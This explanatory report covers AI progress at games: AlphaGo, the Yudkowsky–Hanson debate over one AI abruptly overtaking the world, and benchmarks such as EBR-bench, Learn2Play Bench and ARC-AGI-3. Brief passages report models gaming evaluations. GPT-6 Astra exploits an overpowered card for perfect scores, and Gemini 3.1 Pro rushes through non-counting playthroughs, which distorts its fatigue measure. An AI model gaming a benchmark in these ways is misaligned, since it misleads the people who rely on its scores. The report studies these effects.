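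| Program | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| Most earlier Go programs | up to about 36 | none |
| Facebook's darkfmcts3 | 8 | 64 |
| Smallest AlphaGo | 48 | 1 |
| Largest AlphaGo | 1,920 | 280 |

The smallest version of AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. With the same basic method, more hardware raised its rating from around 2,200, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional one. Brundage concludes that humans may occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill. This is compatible with the decades in the table above, because a laboratory using hundreds of processors at once can gain much more skill than a year of ordinary progress brings.

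DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while most Go programs came from one or two people or a small university group. Its team included experts on computer Go and had a large collection of human games. Go programs had also already begun to improve faster. Facebook's program, for example, had risen two or three ranks in a few months by using neural networks.

Experts disagreed about how far off a superhuman Go program was. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, expected it to take another decade, while the games researcher Michael Bowling said five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. Brundage counts this as one year off. One successful forecast isn't much evidence for the method. The trend also slowed after 2011, so extending it a few years later would probably have given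 a later date.

Brundage's case for discounting the jump is strong for the first AlphaGo but weaker for AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and played on only four of Google's specialised chips. AlphaGo Zero was still expensive to develop. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that the computation cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports a 300,000-fold increase in computation from AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network of 2012, which is about 18 doublings in five years. Earlier Go programs improved without a comparable increase, so their rate of one stone a year was a poor guide to what a rich laboratory could do.

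### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether a single AI system could improve so abruptly that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario usually called "foom".

*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats AlphaGo Zero as evidence for an abrupt advance in AI. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human, without any AI needing to improve itself. AlphaGo Zero also discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, used one fairly simple network and came from one laboratory. Yudkowsky contrasted this with Hanson's position, as he understood it, that AI progress would depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on specialised parts made by many companies. Those requirements would prevent one system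 from making rapid gains in many fields at once.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI and that Go allows self-play because it is a closed system. But people took centuries to learn to play it. Anyone who expects slow progress elsewhere must therefore assume that the real world contains essential facts that an AI can't learn quickly, even though people learn them from one another.

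Hanson replied that the dispute was about one system outgrowing everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as an addition to the simple, general tools computer science already had that are superhuman at particular jobs, such as sorting lists and fitting straight lines to data. Most practical problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is usually the main difficulty. Averaged over all fields, progress had been slow, and at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. The complexity of the most capable broad systems would be better evidence. Hanson conceded that neither view was easy to disprove.

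Yudkowsky's figure of three days comes from a training curve and measures how fast a finished method runs. His figure of two years comes from a year-by-year curve and reflects the people, money and computers that DeepMind brought to Go. Neither figure measures how long researchers would need to find an equally good method for a field without fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited easy practice. To extend his argument from Go to general AI, Yudkowsky has to assume that simple methods will also work in such fields, and that one project will get far enough ahead that others can't catch up. Hanson has to assume that broad ability requires many separately built parts.

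Language models are the most important later evidence, and on breadth they favour Yudkowsky. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo says much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple standard design with a lot of computation beat many specialised programs. This counts against Hanson's premise about separate parts. But these models became broad by learning from accumulated human knowledge in the form of writing, which AlphaGo Zero did not use, so they don't show that an AI can do without that knowledge outside closed games.

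So far, the evidence favours Hanson on whether one project would get far ahead of the others. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability by the research group Epoch AI. Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Three companies were nearly equal on the index in October 2026, nine years after AlphaGo Zero.

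Progress has nevertheless sped up, which makes estimates based on past rates less reliable. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. But this acceleration happened over years and across several companies. It doesn't show what would happen if AI systems took over most of the work of improving AI, which Yudkowsky's original argument was mainly about.

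### Slay the Spire in 2026

Language models have also improved rapidly in recent months at Slay the Spire, a single-player card game in which the player climbs a tower, fights monsters with a deck of cards and chooses new cards along the way. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports results from SpireClimb, Epoch AI's benchmark for the game. By October 2026, the leading models were winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, though they could barely win a few months earlier. Mantell and Stewart estimate that this improvement took six months.

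This progress came from successive models, like the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores the same year. How much room for improvement seems to remain depends on the setting. At the easiest setting, the models have less than 10 percentage points left to gain, so further improvement will barely show, but at the hardest they still lose at least four games in five.

A specialised program shows how much room for improvement remains. *Amber Eye*, by the pseudonymous programmer 8e9f, describes an engine trained in the style of AlphaZero, starting with almost no knowledge of the game. After about a month on a desktop computer, it won 90 of 100 games at the highest difficulty with one of the game's characters. By then it had played 13.8 million games, which would take a person more than 1,500 years at an hour per game. The engine's result came from intensive practice at one game, whereas general-purpose models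 bring a great deal of knowledge from elsewhere, so the gap in win rates is weak evidence of which learns more efficiently.

A sudden rise on a game benchmark can also have a trivial cause. On a benchmark based on the board game Earthborne Rangers, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, a researcher's profile page from Epoch AI. Epoch AI has since banned the card and warns that new scores may not be directly comparable with older ones, although it is reasonably confident that the ban would not have changed the older models' results.

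## How language-model agents improve when they replay a game

Win rates at Slay the Spire rose because companies released better models. A practice curve instead tracks one model with fixed weights as it replays a game. In July 2026, the leading models' practice curves for one complex board game were flat, but by the end of the year some newer models clearly improved with practice.

### How a model with fixed weights can learn

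A language model's next move depends on its weights and on its context, the text it receives as input. After the first attempt at a game, the harness can add a record of that attempt to the context for the second. The weights stay the same, but the model now has information from the first attempt and may choose different moves.

For example, in Poisoner, one of the games in Learn2Play Bench, the player chooses dishes for a king and must work out his taste from which ones he accepts. The king's taste stays the same across episodes, although the menu changes. In one run that Li and colleagues describe, Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted in the first two episodes and concluded that sourness didn't matter. In the third, the king accepted a dish that wasn't hot, so Kimi K3 ruled out temperature and tested saltiness next. GPT-5 Mini also kept notes, but they described a policy of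 always picking the same position on the menu. In three of its first five episodes, it served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had refused some of the dishes in that position.

The record may be the complete history of earlier attempts, a list of lessons the model writes after each one, a revised set of instructions, or a collection of action sequences that worked. Because the context has a limited size, the harness in a long game also has to replace older text with a summary from time to time, which is called compaction. The model then loses any detail that is in neither the summary nor its notes.

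### Separating practice from prior knowledge

A high first score can come from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, rather than from practice. A later rise can also reflect existing knowledge instead of new learning, because a model may need an attempt or two to identify what knowledge applies.

Besides choosing obscure games or writing new ones, researchers can use tasks that require memory. Snorkel AI (2026) describes Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark presented by Parth Asawa of UC Berkeley. Its task sequences contain a hidden pattern that only a system with memory can discover, so researchers can check whether working on the first nine problems helps a system solve the tenth.

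A control without memory is useful in any game. On Learn2Play Bench, Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4 points with its full history and lost 5.1 without it, a difference of 16.5 points. Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points with the history and 0.3 without it, a difference of 16.6 points. The raw gains suggest that Kimi K3 learned about 50% more than Opus 5, but after allowing for the control, the two benefited almost equally from the history.

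### Four measures of a practice curve

Li and colleagues first put every game on a common scale by dividing the score by a reference score and multiplying by 100. The reference is the best possible score in 14 of the 20 games and a less certain figure in the other six. Each system plays each game in three separate trials of *T* episodes, where *T* is 5 for most games and 10 for the five hardest. If *y*_t is the average score of the three trials in episode *t*, the measures for one game are:

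- Max: the best score in each trial, averaged over the three trials.
- Mean: (*y*_1 + … + *y*_T) / *T*.
- Learning Gain: the average of the last *k* values of *y* minus the average of the first *k*, where *k* is 2 in a five-episode game and 3 in a ten-episode game.
- Learning Slope: the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the values of *y*, or Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y*_t − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)², where *t̄* and *ȳ* are the averages of *t* and *y*.

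Suppose an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 60 in every trial. Its Max is 60 and its Mean is 44. Its Learning Gain is 60 − 25 = 35 points, and its Learning Slope is 11 points per episode.

Max can be high without any learning because it is the score of the best attempt, which may just be lucky. Opus 5 without memory had a Max of 53.4 and a Mean of 36.6, although its scores fell from the early episodes to the late ones. The slope depends on the number of episodes. A steady rise of 36 points from the first episode to the last is a slope of 9 points per episode in a five-episode game and 4 in a ten-episode game. The overall figures average five-episode and ten-episode games together, with each of the five hardest games counted three times.

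OpenCode is a general-purpose harness, while Claude Code and Codex are the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models.

| Player | Mean | Max | Learning Slope | Learning Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 61.0 | 80.1 | 5.22 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 56.1 | 76.2 | 5.88 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 53.8 | 74.5 | 5.13 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 51.1 | 72.5 | 6.30 | 25.2 |
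| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 41.1 | 57.0 | 3.71 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | 22.3 | 34.0 | 1.83 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.3 | 81.8 | 6.59 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 54.8 | 74.3 | 5.66 | 22.2 |
| Best person in each game | 53.5 | 84.3 | 7.33 | 21.6 |
| Average person | 31.2 | 43.6 | 2.72 | 10.4 |

Among the eleven models in OpenCode, Opus 5.5 had the best scores and Qwen 3.8 Max had the steepest slope. Qwen started lower, so it had more room to improve, but room to improve isn't enough by itself, since GPT-5 Mini had the most and improved least.

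Both rankings also depend on the harness. The older Opus 5 in Claude Code had a higher Mean than Opus 5.5 in OpenCode, and a steeper slope than Qwen. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to Codex raised its Mean by nearly 14 points and its slope by about half. Li and colleagues think this is because companies train their models in their own harnesses and adapt the harnesses to the models. A practice curve, like an ARC-AGI-3 score, therefore describes a model and a harness together.

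### Complete histories and written rules

The learning curve also depends on what record of earlier episodes the agent is given. Kimi K3 did better on all four measures with the complete history in its prompt than with any method that processed that history. Its slope was 4.69 with the complete history, compared with 1.01 with EvoTest, which rewrites the model's instructions after each episode.

Li and colleagues suggest that a summary can turn incomplete evidence into a firm rule. In one run of GemForge, a game in which the player combines gems to make more valuable ones, Opus 5 with EvoTest tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its revised instructions then ruled out all fusion at that level and the next, including untested combinations. A complete history would have shown that only one fusion had failed. Its scores in that run were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83.

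In this example a rule stopped progress, but complete histories weren't always better. With Opus 5, EvoTest had the highest Max and Mean of the methods Li and colleagues compared, and Reflexion, in which the model writes down lessons after each episode, had a slightly steeper slope than the complete history. Averaged over Kimi K3, Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini, the complete history led on every measure except Max.

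Including the complete history in every prompt takes more computation. Kimi K3 used 56% fewer input tokens (the units of text a model processes) in OpenCode than with the complete history, and it scored higher. A learning curve whose horizontal axis counts only attempts doesn't show this difference in token use.

### The best of 25 people

The best human players reached a higher Max than any model in any harness, 84.3 against 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. Li and colleagues picked the highest scorer among the 21 to 30 college students who played each game, so the best player could be a different student in each of the 20 games. The models' figures average three trials without this selection.

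Selection of this kind can raise a score a lot. If 25 people were each equally likely to get any score from 0 to 100, their scores would average 50, but the best score would average about 96. The average participant's Max was 43.6, and ten of the eleven models beat that in OpenCode. The results are good evidence that some people can find better strategies than these models, but they don't show that people in general learn these games better.

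The students also could not use code, while some agents wrote programs to work out hidden rules. In Model Auditor, where players test an unfamiliar machine and then predict its outputs, the two highest-scoring students had almost stopped testing by the fourth episode. One ran 40 tests in the first episode and none in the last, perhaps because testing took effort.

Li and colleagues also compared how people and agents changed their play. In games with a fixed layout, they measured how similar action sequences were in consecutive episodes, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.54 for the three best people in each game and 0.66 for the Opus 5 agents, which suggests that the people explored more. The people followed a drop in score with their best result so far in a third of cases, compared with 22% for the agents. This second comparison is weak because it rests on only 39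 drops, and choosing people for their high peaks makes new personal bests more likely in the sample.

### Repeating the same game or a changed one

Ten of the 20 games change between episodes. The menu, the guests or the layout is new each time, but the hidden rules stay the same. To measure the effect of these changes, Li and colleagues also ran a version of each game that was identical in all ten episodes. These are some of the slopes:

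| System | Same game repeated | Details changed each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 had the steepest learning curve of the nine systems tested when the game repeated exactly and the second-shallowest when its details changed. A large part of its improvement in the repeated games must have come from remembering particular choices, much as the Brute memorised Atari moves. Opus 5 kept most of its slope when the details changed. In SynergyCorp, a game about office promotion, it applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss from scratch.

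Qwen and Sol in Codex improved slightly faster when the details changed, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

### EBR-bench, July to December 2026

Epoch AI's benchmark EBR-bench uses one long game, Earthborne Rangers, instead of many short ones. In this board game, played mostly with cards, the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI chose it because it is fairly obscure and needs little visual skill. The benchmark covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours and contain 21 objectives.

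Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, although they could take notes and only the last six playthroughs counted. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the previous year's GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 because they started higher, not because they learned more. Plotting these models' scores by year would therefore show a rising curve, even though each model's practice curve was flat.

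The models' mistakes help explain their results. In Earthborne Rangers, damage (called fatigue) removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play takes 3.5 fatigue per round and gets about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round and got fewer than 8 rounds, so they had about half as many rounds as the expert to complete objectives. They also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest.

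Better notes would have helped only somewhat. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A more detailed guide later helped more. The models therefore fell short in July partly because they failed to write useful notes and partly because they failed to act on their notes.

In playthroughs 21 to 24, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended each game as quickly as possible to reach the ones that counted, so it took very little fatigue. Its fatigue curve therefore improved sharply for a reason unrelated to skill.

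The human figures in July were rough. The expert score of 20 out of 21 came from one player's memory of a recent game, and Epoch AI guessed that new players would score between 0 and 8. It then recruited 15 people with different amounts of experience for a proper comparison between 15 July and 15 August. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that two dropped out and the best of the other 13 scored 21. Participants could play up to ten times, and their last two playthroughs counted. They earned $30 an hour plus a bonus for high scores.

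In the same period, Epoch AI switched from scoring a model by the average of its last playthroughs to scoring it by the better of its last two. If a model is equally likely to score 4 or 10, the old method gives it 7 on average and the new one 8.5, so part of any rise between July and later months may be due to the new method. When the harness compacted the context earlier, GPT-5.5 scored nearly three objectives more, while Claude Fable 5 scored 2.5 fewer.

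### The banned card

GPT-6 Astra then achieved perfect scores using a card that lets a player avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had also used the card, but none had found how to exploit it fully. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September and described the episode in an update on 7 October.

Finding such a card could count as learning, and Epoch AI accepts that the strategy was legitimate. It banned the card to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of a single trick. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the comparison with people less fair, because the human participants played before the ban and the best of them used the card to set the top human score.

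To measure learning, Epoch AI compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score in a separate run of only two, in which it has to score well immediately. In July, the differences were close to zero or negative. By October, the difference was 5 objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one experimental setting, and 2 to 3 for other leading models.

In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou then identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Gemini 4 Neon came out in November 2026, so this change took less than half a year. Calling these models the first is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's gain of 5 objectives in October, unless that gain depended on its experimental setting.

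"Almost as much as humans" also needs to be read carefully, because Epoch AI calculates learning differently for people. No one can learn the game from scratch twice, so a person's learning score is the difference between their scores in the last two playthroughs and the first two of the same run. People knew that their early playthroughs didn't count, which may have lowered their starting scores and made them seem to learn more, though Epoch AI found no sign in the records that anyone had played those rounds carelessly. On the other hand, participants who already knew the game had less left to learn.

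A July audit by Generality Labs, a company that reviews benchmarks, praised the game but concluded that the note-taking and compaction setup held the models back. Epoch AI partly agrees, but it declined to make models reorganise their notes regularly because it considers good note-taking part of the ability being tested. The flat July curves therefore apply to those models in a simple harness, and a better harness might have produced some learning.

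### EdgeBench and its average curve

*EdgeBench* (2026), published on 2 July under Doubao, the AI brand of the Chinese company ByteDance, follows agents for much longer. It has 134 tasks in six families, and each run lasts at least 12 hours, with some lasting more than 72. The agent receives feedback during a run and can keep improving its work. Eight of the tasks are games, including NetHack, Dungeon Crawl and Wesnoth. People have written about these games online for many years, so models probably know a good deal about them before they start.

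The main result draws on about 38,000 hours of runs. The average score follows a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve when time is on a logarithmic scale, with an R² of 0.998. An R² of 0.998 means that the formula accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average scores. In its simplest form, a log-sigmoid is

*S*(*t*) = *A* / (1 + (*t*_0 / *t*)^*k*)

where *A* is the level the score approaches, *t*_0 is the time at which it reaches half that level, and *k* sets how steeply it rises.

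Individual tasks may not follow the formula even when their average fits it this closely. Suppose the score on every task stays at 0 until the agent finds the solution and then jumps to 1. If the agent has solved 20% of the tasks after 1 hour, 50% after 4 hours, 75% after 12 and 90% after 36, the average follows the formula exactly, with *A* = 1, *t*_0 = 4 hours and *k* = 1. None of the individual curves is S-shaped, so this is another case of the averaging artefact.

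Single practice curves can change abruptly. In RedEye, a Learn2Play game about rescuing passengers, one run of Opus 5 failed at first, then combined clues from several characters and scored 100 in the ninth and tenth episodes. The R² of the EdgeBench formula measures how well it fits the average curve. To show that the formula also describes single tasks, researchers would have to fit it to the early part of each task's curve and test its predictions for the rest.

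The average also contains little information about games. If all tasks count equally, the eight games make up 6% of it, so the overall curve could look much the same even if agents made no progress in any game.

EdgeBench also reports that learning speed doubles about every three months across successive models, a 16-fold increase per year. If doubling the speed means reaching the same score in half the time, a score that takes 12 hours now would take 45 minutes a year later. But a model that starts with more relevant knowledge will also reach a given score sooner, even if it learns no faster from experience. The older EBR-bench results show that this can happen, since scores rose between model generations while learning from practice stayed near zero.

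### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when a player is so close to the highest possible score that further improvement can't show. Here are three invented agents that play the same game ten times, with a maximum score of 100:

| Scores over ten episodes | Mean | Learning Gain | Learning Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, then 100 every time | 99 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 40, 70, then 100 every time | 91 | 30 | 4.5 |
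| 40, 45, 50 and so on up to 85 | 62.5 | 35 | 5.0 |

The agent that gradually rises to 85 has the largest gain and the steepest slope, although another agent with the same starting score masters the game by the third episode. The agent that starts at 90 seems to learn little because it can gain only 10 points.

The score ceiling may account for part of Qwen's lead over Opus 5.5 in slope. Opus 5.5's average Max of 80.1 leaves room for improvement overall, but could include many games at or near 100. The ceiling could also make the slopes in the repeated games too low, since an agent that masters an unchanging game early has a flat curve for the remaining episodes. On EBR-bench, a model that completed all 21 objectives in its first two playthroughs could not have a learning score above zero.

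One correction is to measure the share of the remaining gap that the agent closes, (last score − first score) / (100 − first score). This gives 100% for the first two agents and 75% for the one that reaches 85. The measure is unreliable near the top, where a rise from 98 to 99 counts as closing half the gap. Using a harder version of the game is often better. On the hardest setting of Slay the Spire, for example, the leading models still lose most of their games.

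A flat curve near the maximum score means that the player has little left to gain, but the flat curves on EBR-bench in July came from models that still had most of the objectives to complete. A curve can also flatten in the middle when the player stops trying new options. In one GemForge run, Opus 5 adopted a rule after a failed fusion never to combine third-level gems, treated its list of recipes as complete and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible score was 791.

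## First attempts at unfamiliar games: the ARC-AGI-3 test

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player learns an unfamiliar game during the first attempt. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released it in March 2026. It consists of 135 small puzzle games from the foundation's own studio. Players get no instructions and have to figure out what the controls do and how to win.

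*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player moves by pressing one of up to five keys, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine its rules with new ones.

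The designers tried to make every game different from the others. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions. They also tried to rule out winning by luck. Random play was generally supposed to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but they allowed easier opening levels, including one that random play solves once in 355 tries.

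ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition.

### Scoring by actions

The score depends on the number of actions, meaning moves that affect the game. Reasoning and calculation between moves don't count, so the number of actions measures a system's experience but not its computation.

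ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule. For each level that the AI completes, its score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

and an unfinished level scores 0. The score for a game is the average over its levels, weighted by level number, so the third level counts three times as much as the first. The total is the plain average over all the games.

Suppose a game has three levels, with human baselines of 10, 20 and 30 actions. An agent takes 10 actions on the first level and 40 on the second, then fails the third. Its score for the game is

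(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 25%

even though it finished two levels out of three. An agent that finished all three levels with twice as many actions as the human baseline would also score 25%. The total alone doesn't show whether an agent gets stuck or wastes moves.

ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions because an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half marks. Squaring can also make a curve drawn from these scores steepen near the top even when the number of wasted moves falls at a steady rate. If an agent finishes every level, cutting its actions from three times the human number to twice raises its score from 11% to 25%, and cutting them further to the human number raises it to 100%.

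An agent can score at most 115% on a level, which stops one shortcut from dominating the result. Its score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, which is 50% for the agent that failed the third level. Because a level can score above 100%, an agent can get a perfect game score without matching the human baseline on every level. An agent that took 9, 18 and 32 actions in the same game would score 100%, because it used fewer actions than the baseline on the first two levels, which makes up for the two extra actions on the third.

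To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn no more than 4%. But an agent has to complete the levels in order, so one that is stopped also can't do better on later levels.

### The human players

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 across 414 candidate games. Participants played for 90 minutes, had one attempt at each game, and earned about $130 plus $5 for every game they completed.

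ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed it, and revised or dropped the rest. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody can complete each one, not that most people can. On the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of those games, fewer than half the players succeeded. These five show how much the rate varies:

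| Game | Attempts | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

Some games were hard at the beginning and others at the end. In cd82, two of the 11 players never got past the second level, but most of the others completed the game. In bp35, at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more of the nine levels, but only two completed all nine.

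The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If an even number of players completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. The baseline excludes players who got stuck, but an agent that gets stuck scores 0, so an ordinary participant would score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the official records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. An AI that scores 60% might therefore be less efficient than the people who completed the levels but still do better than the average person who tried.

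The baseline was originally the second-best player, and a level could earn at most 100%. ARC Prize found two problems with these rules. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution, so the second-best result depended partly on luck. A player could also beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score less than 100% overall. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the limit to 115%, which increased scores by about half a percentage point, as much as the best model scored at launch.

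### From under 1% to 30%

Before the launch, ARC Prize held a competition with three hidden preview games. The winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58% in August 2025. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen and then explored widely. On the full test in March 2026, the leading language models scored far lower. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

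ARC Prize then studied 160 records of play by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored under 1%. The models often identified what a control did but not how to use it to win. They also misidentified the games as familiar ones, such as Tetris, Breakout and Frogger.

The models sometimes completed a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from that mistake. This supports ARC Prize's decision to give later levels more weight.

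Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Around that time, ARC Prize also reworded its standard prompt to invite models to pass information on to their next turn, so official scores from before and after the change don't come from identical conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July. Two weeks later, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and completed five public games that no model had completed before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

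### Reasoning lost after every move

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI reviewed the model's attempts and found two problems with the official harness. One was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

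The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history holds only about 42 screens, and some levels take 50 actions or more.

OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. With this harness, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. It also spent less time thinking before each action and followed more consistent strategies.

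The lost reasoning may also explain some of the failures ARC Prize saw in GPT-5.5. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect but kept returning to other theories, including Tetris and Pong. ARC Prize concluded that the model had trouble condensing its observations into a theory, but a model that loses its reasoning after every move might well behave the same way. But OpenAI's experiment used only GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show how much the harness reduced GPT-5.5's performance.

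### The case for a common harness

ARC Prize kept its harness simple because people who know the games can build their own insights into a harness, and the score then partly measures those people's intelligence. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also describes a harness that researchers at Duke University developed on three public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. Neither game was among those three, so the harness helped in one new game and not in another. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize suggests when it cites the result as clear evidence that the benefits of such harnesses don't carry over to new games.

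This argument is even weaker against OpenAI's harness. Its two settings contain nothing about puzzle games, and OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. They also make the comparison with people more equal in one respect, since people don't forget their reasoning after each move.

ARC Prize's better argument is that a standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. According to The Decoder, it told OpenAI that official scores exclude providers' special settings for this reason. The standard harness also lets a model keep whatever it writes in its replies, so a model that takes good notes can make up for much of the lost reasoning. ARC Prize expects a future general AI to do this. A low score can therefore come from poor notes as well as poor learning.

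In September, ARC Prize decided to report results with both kinds of harness. The standard harness shows how models compare when each has to select what to write down. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning and uses the provider's own methods for managing long histories. It better indicates how well a model learns a new game in the conditions the model was built for.

### Two series of scores

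These are the main results on the semi-private games:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

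The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the year's results. Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, but those scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the models.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. Its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is the standard score, while its figures for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match their Provider Adapter scores. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2, also listed there, must be a Provider Adapter score, since that model's standard score is much lower. A curve through the whole list would jump in September partly because the harness changed.

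Several news reports made this mistake when GPT-6 Astra came out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%, and the reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW made the same mistake, and gives the correct comparison, which is between 62.7% and 7.8%. Even with the harness held roughly constant, the score rose by about 55 percentage points in two months.

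With the standard harness, the score also depends heavily on how much the model reasons. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra did much better with the Provider Adapter than it did with the standard harness at maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

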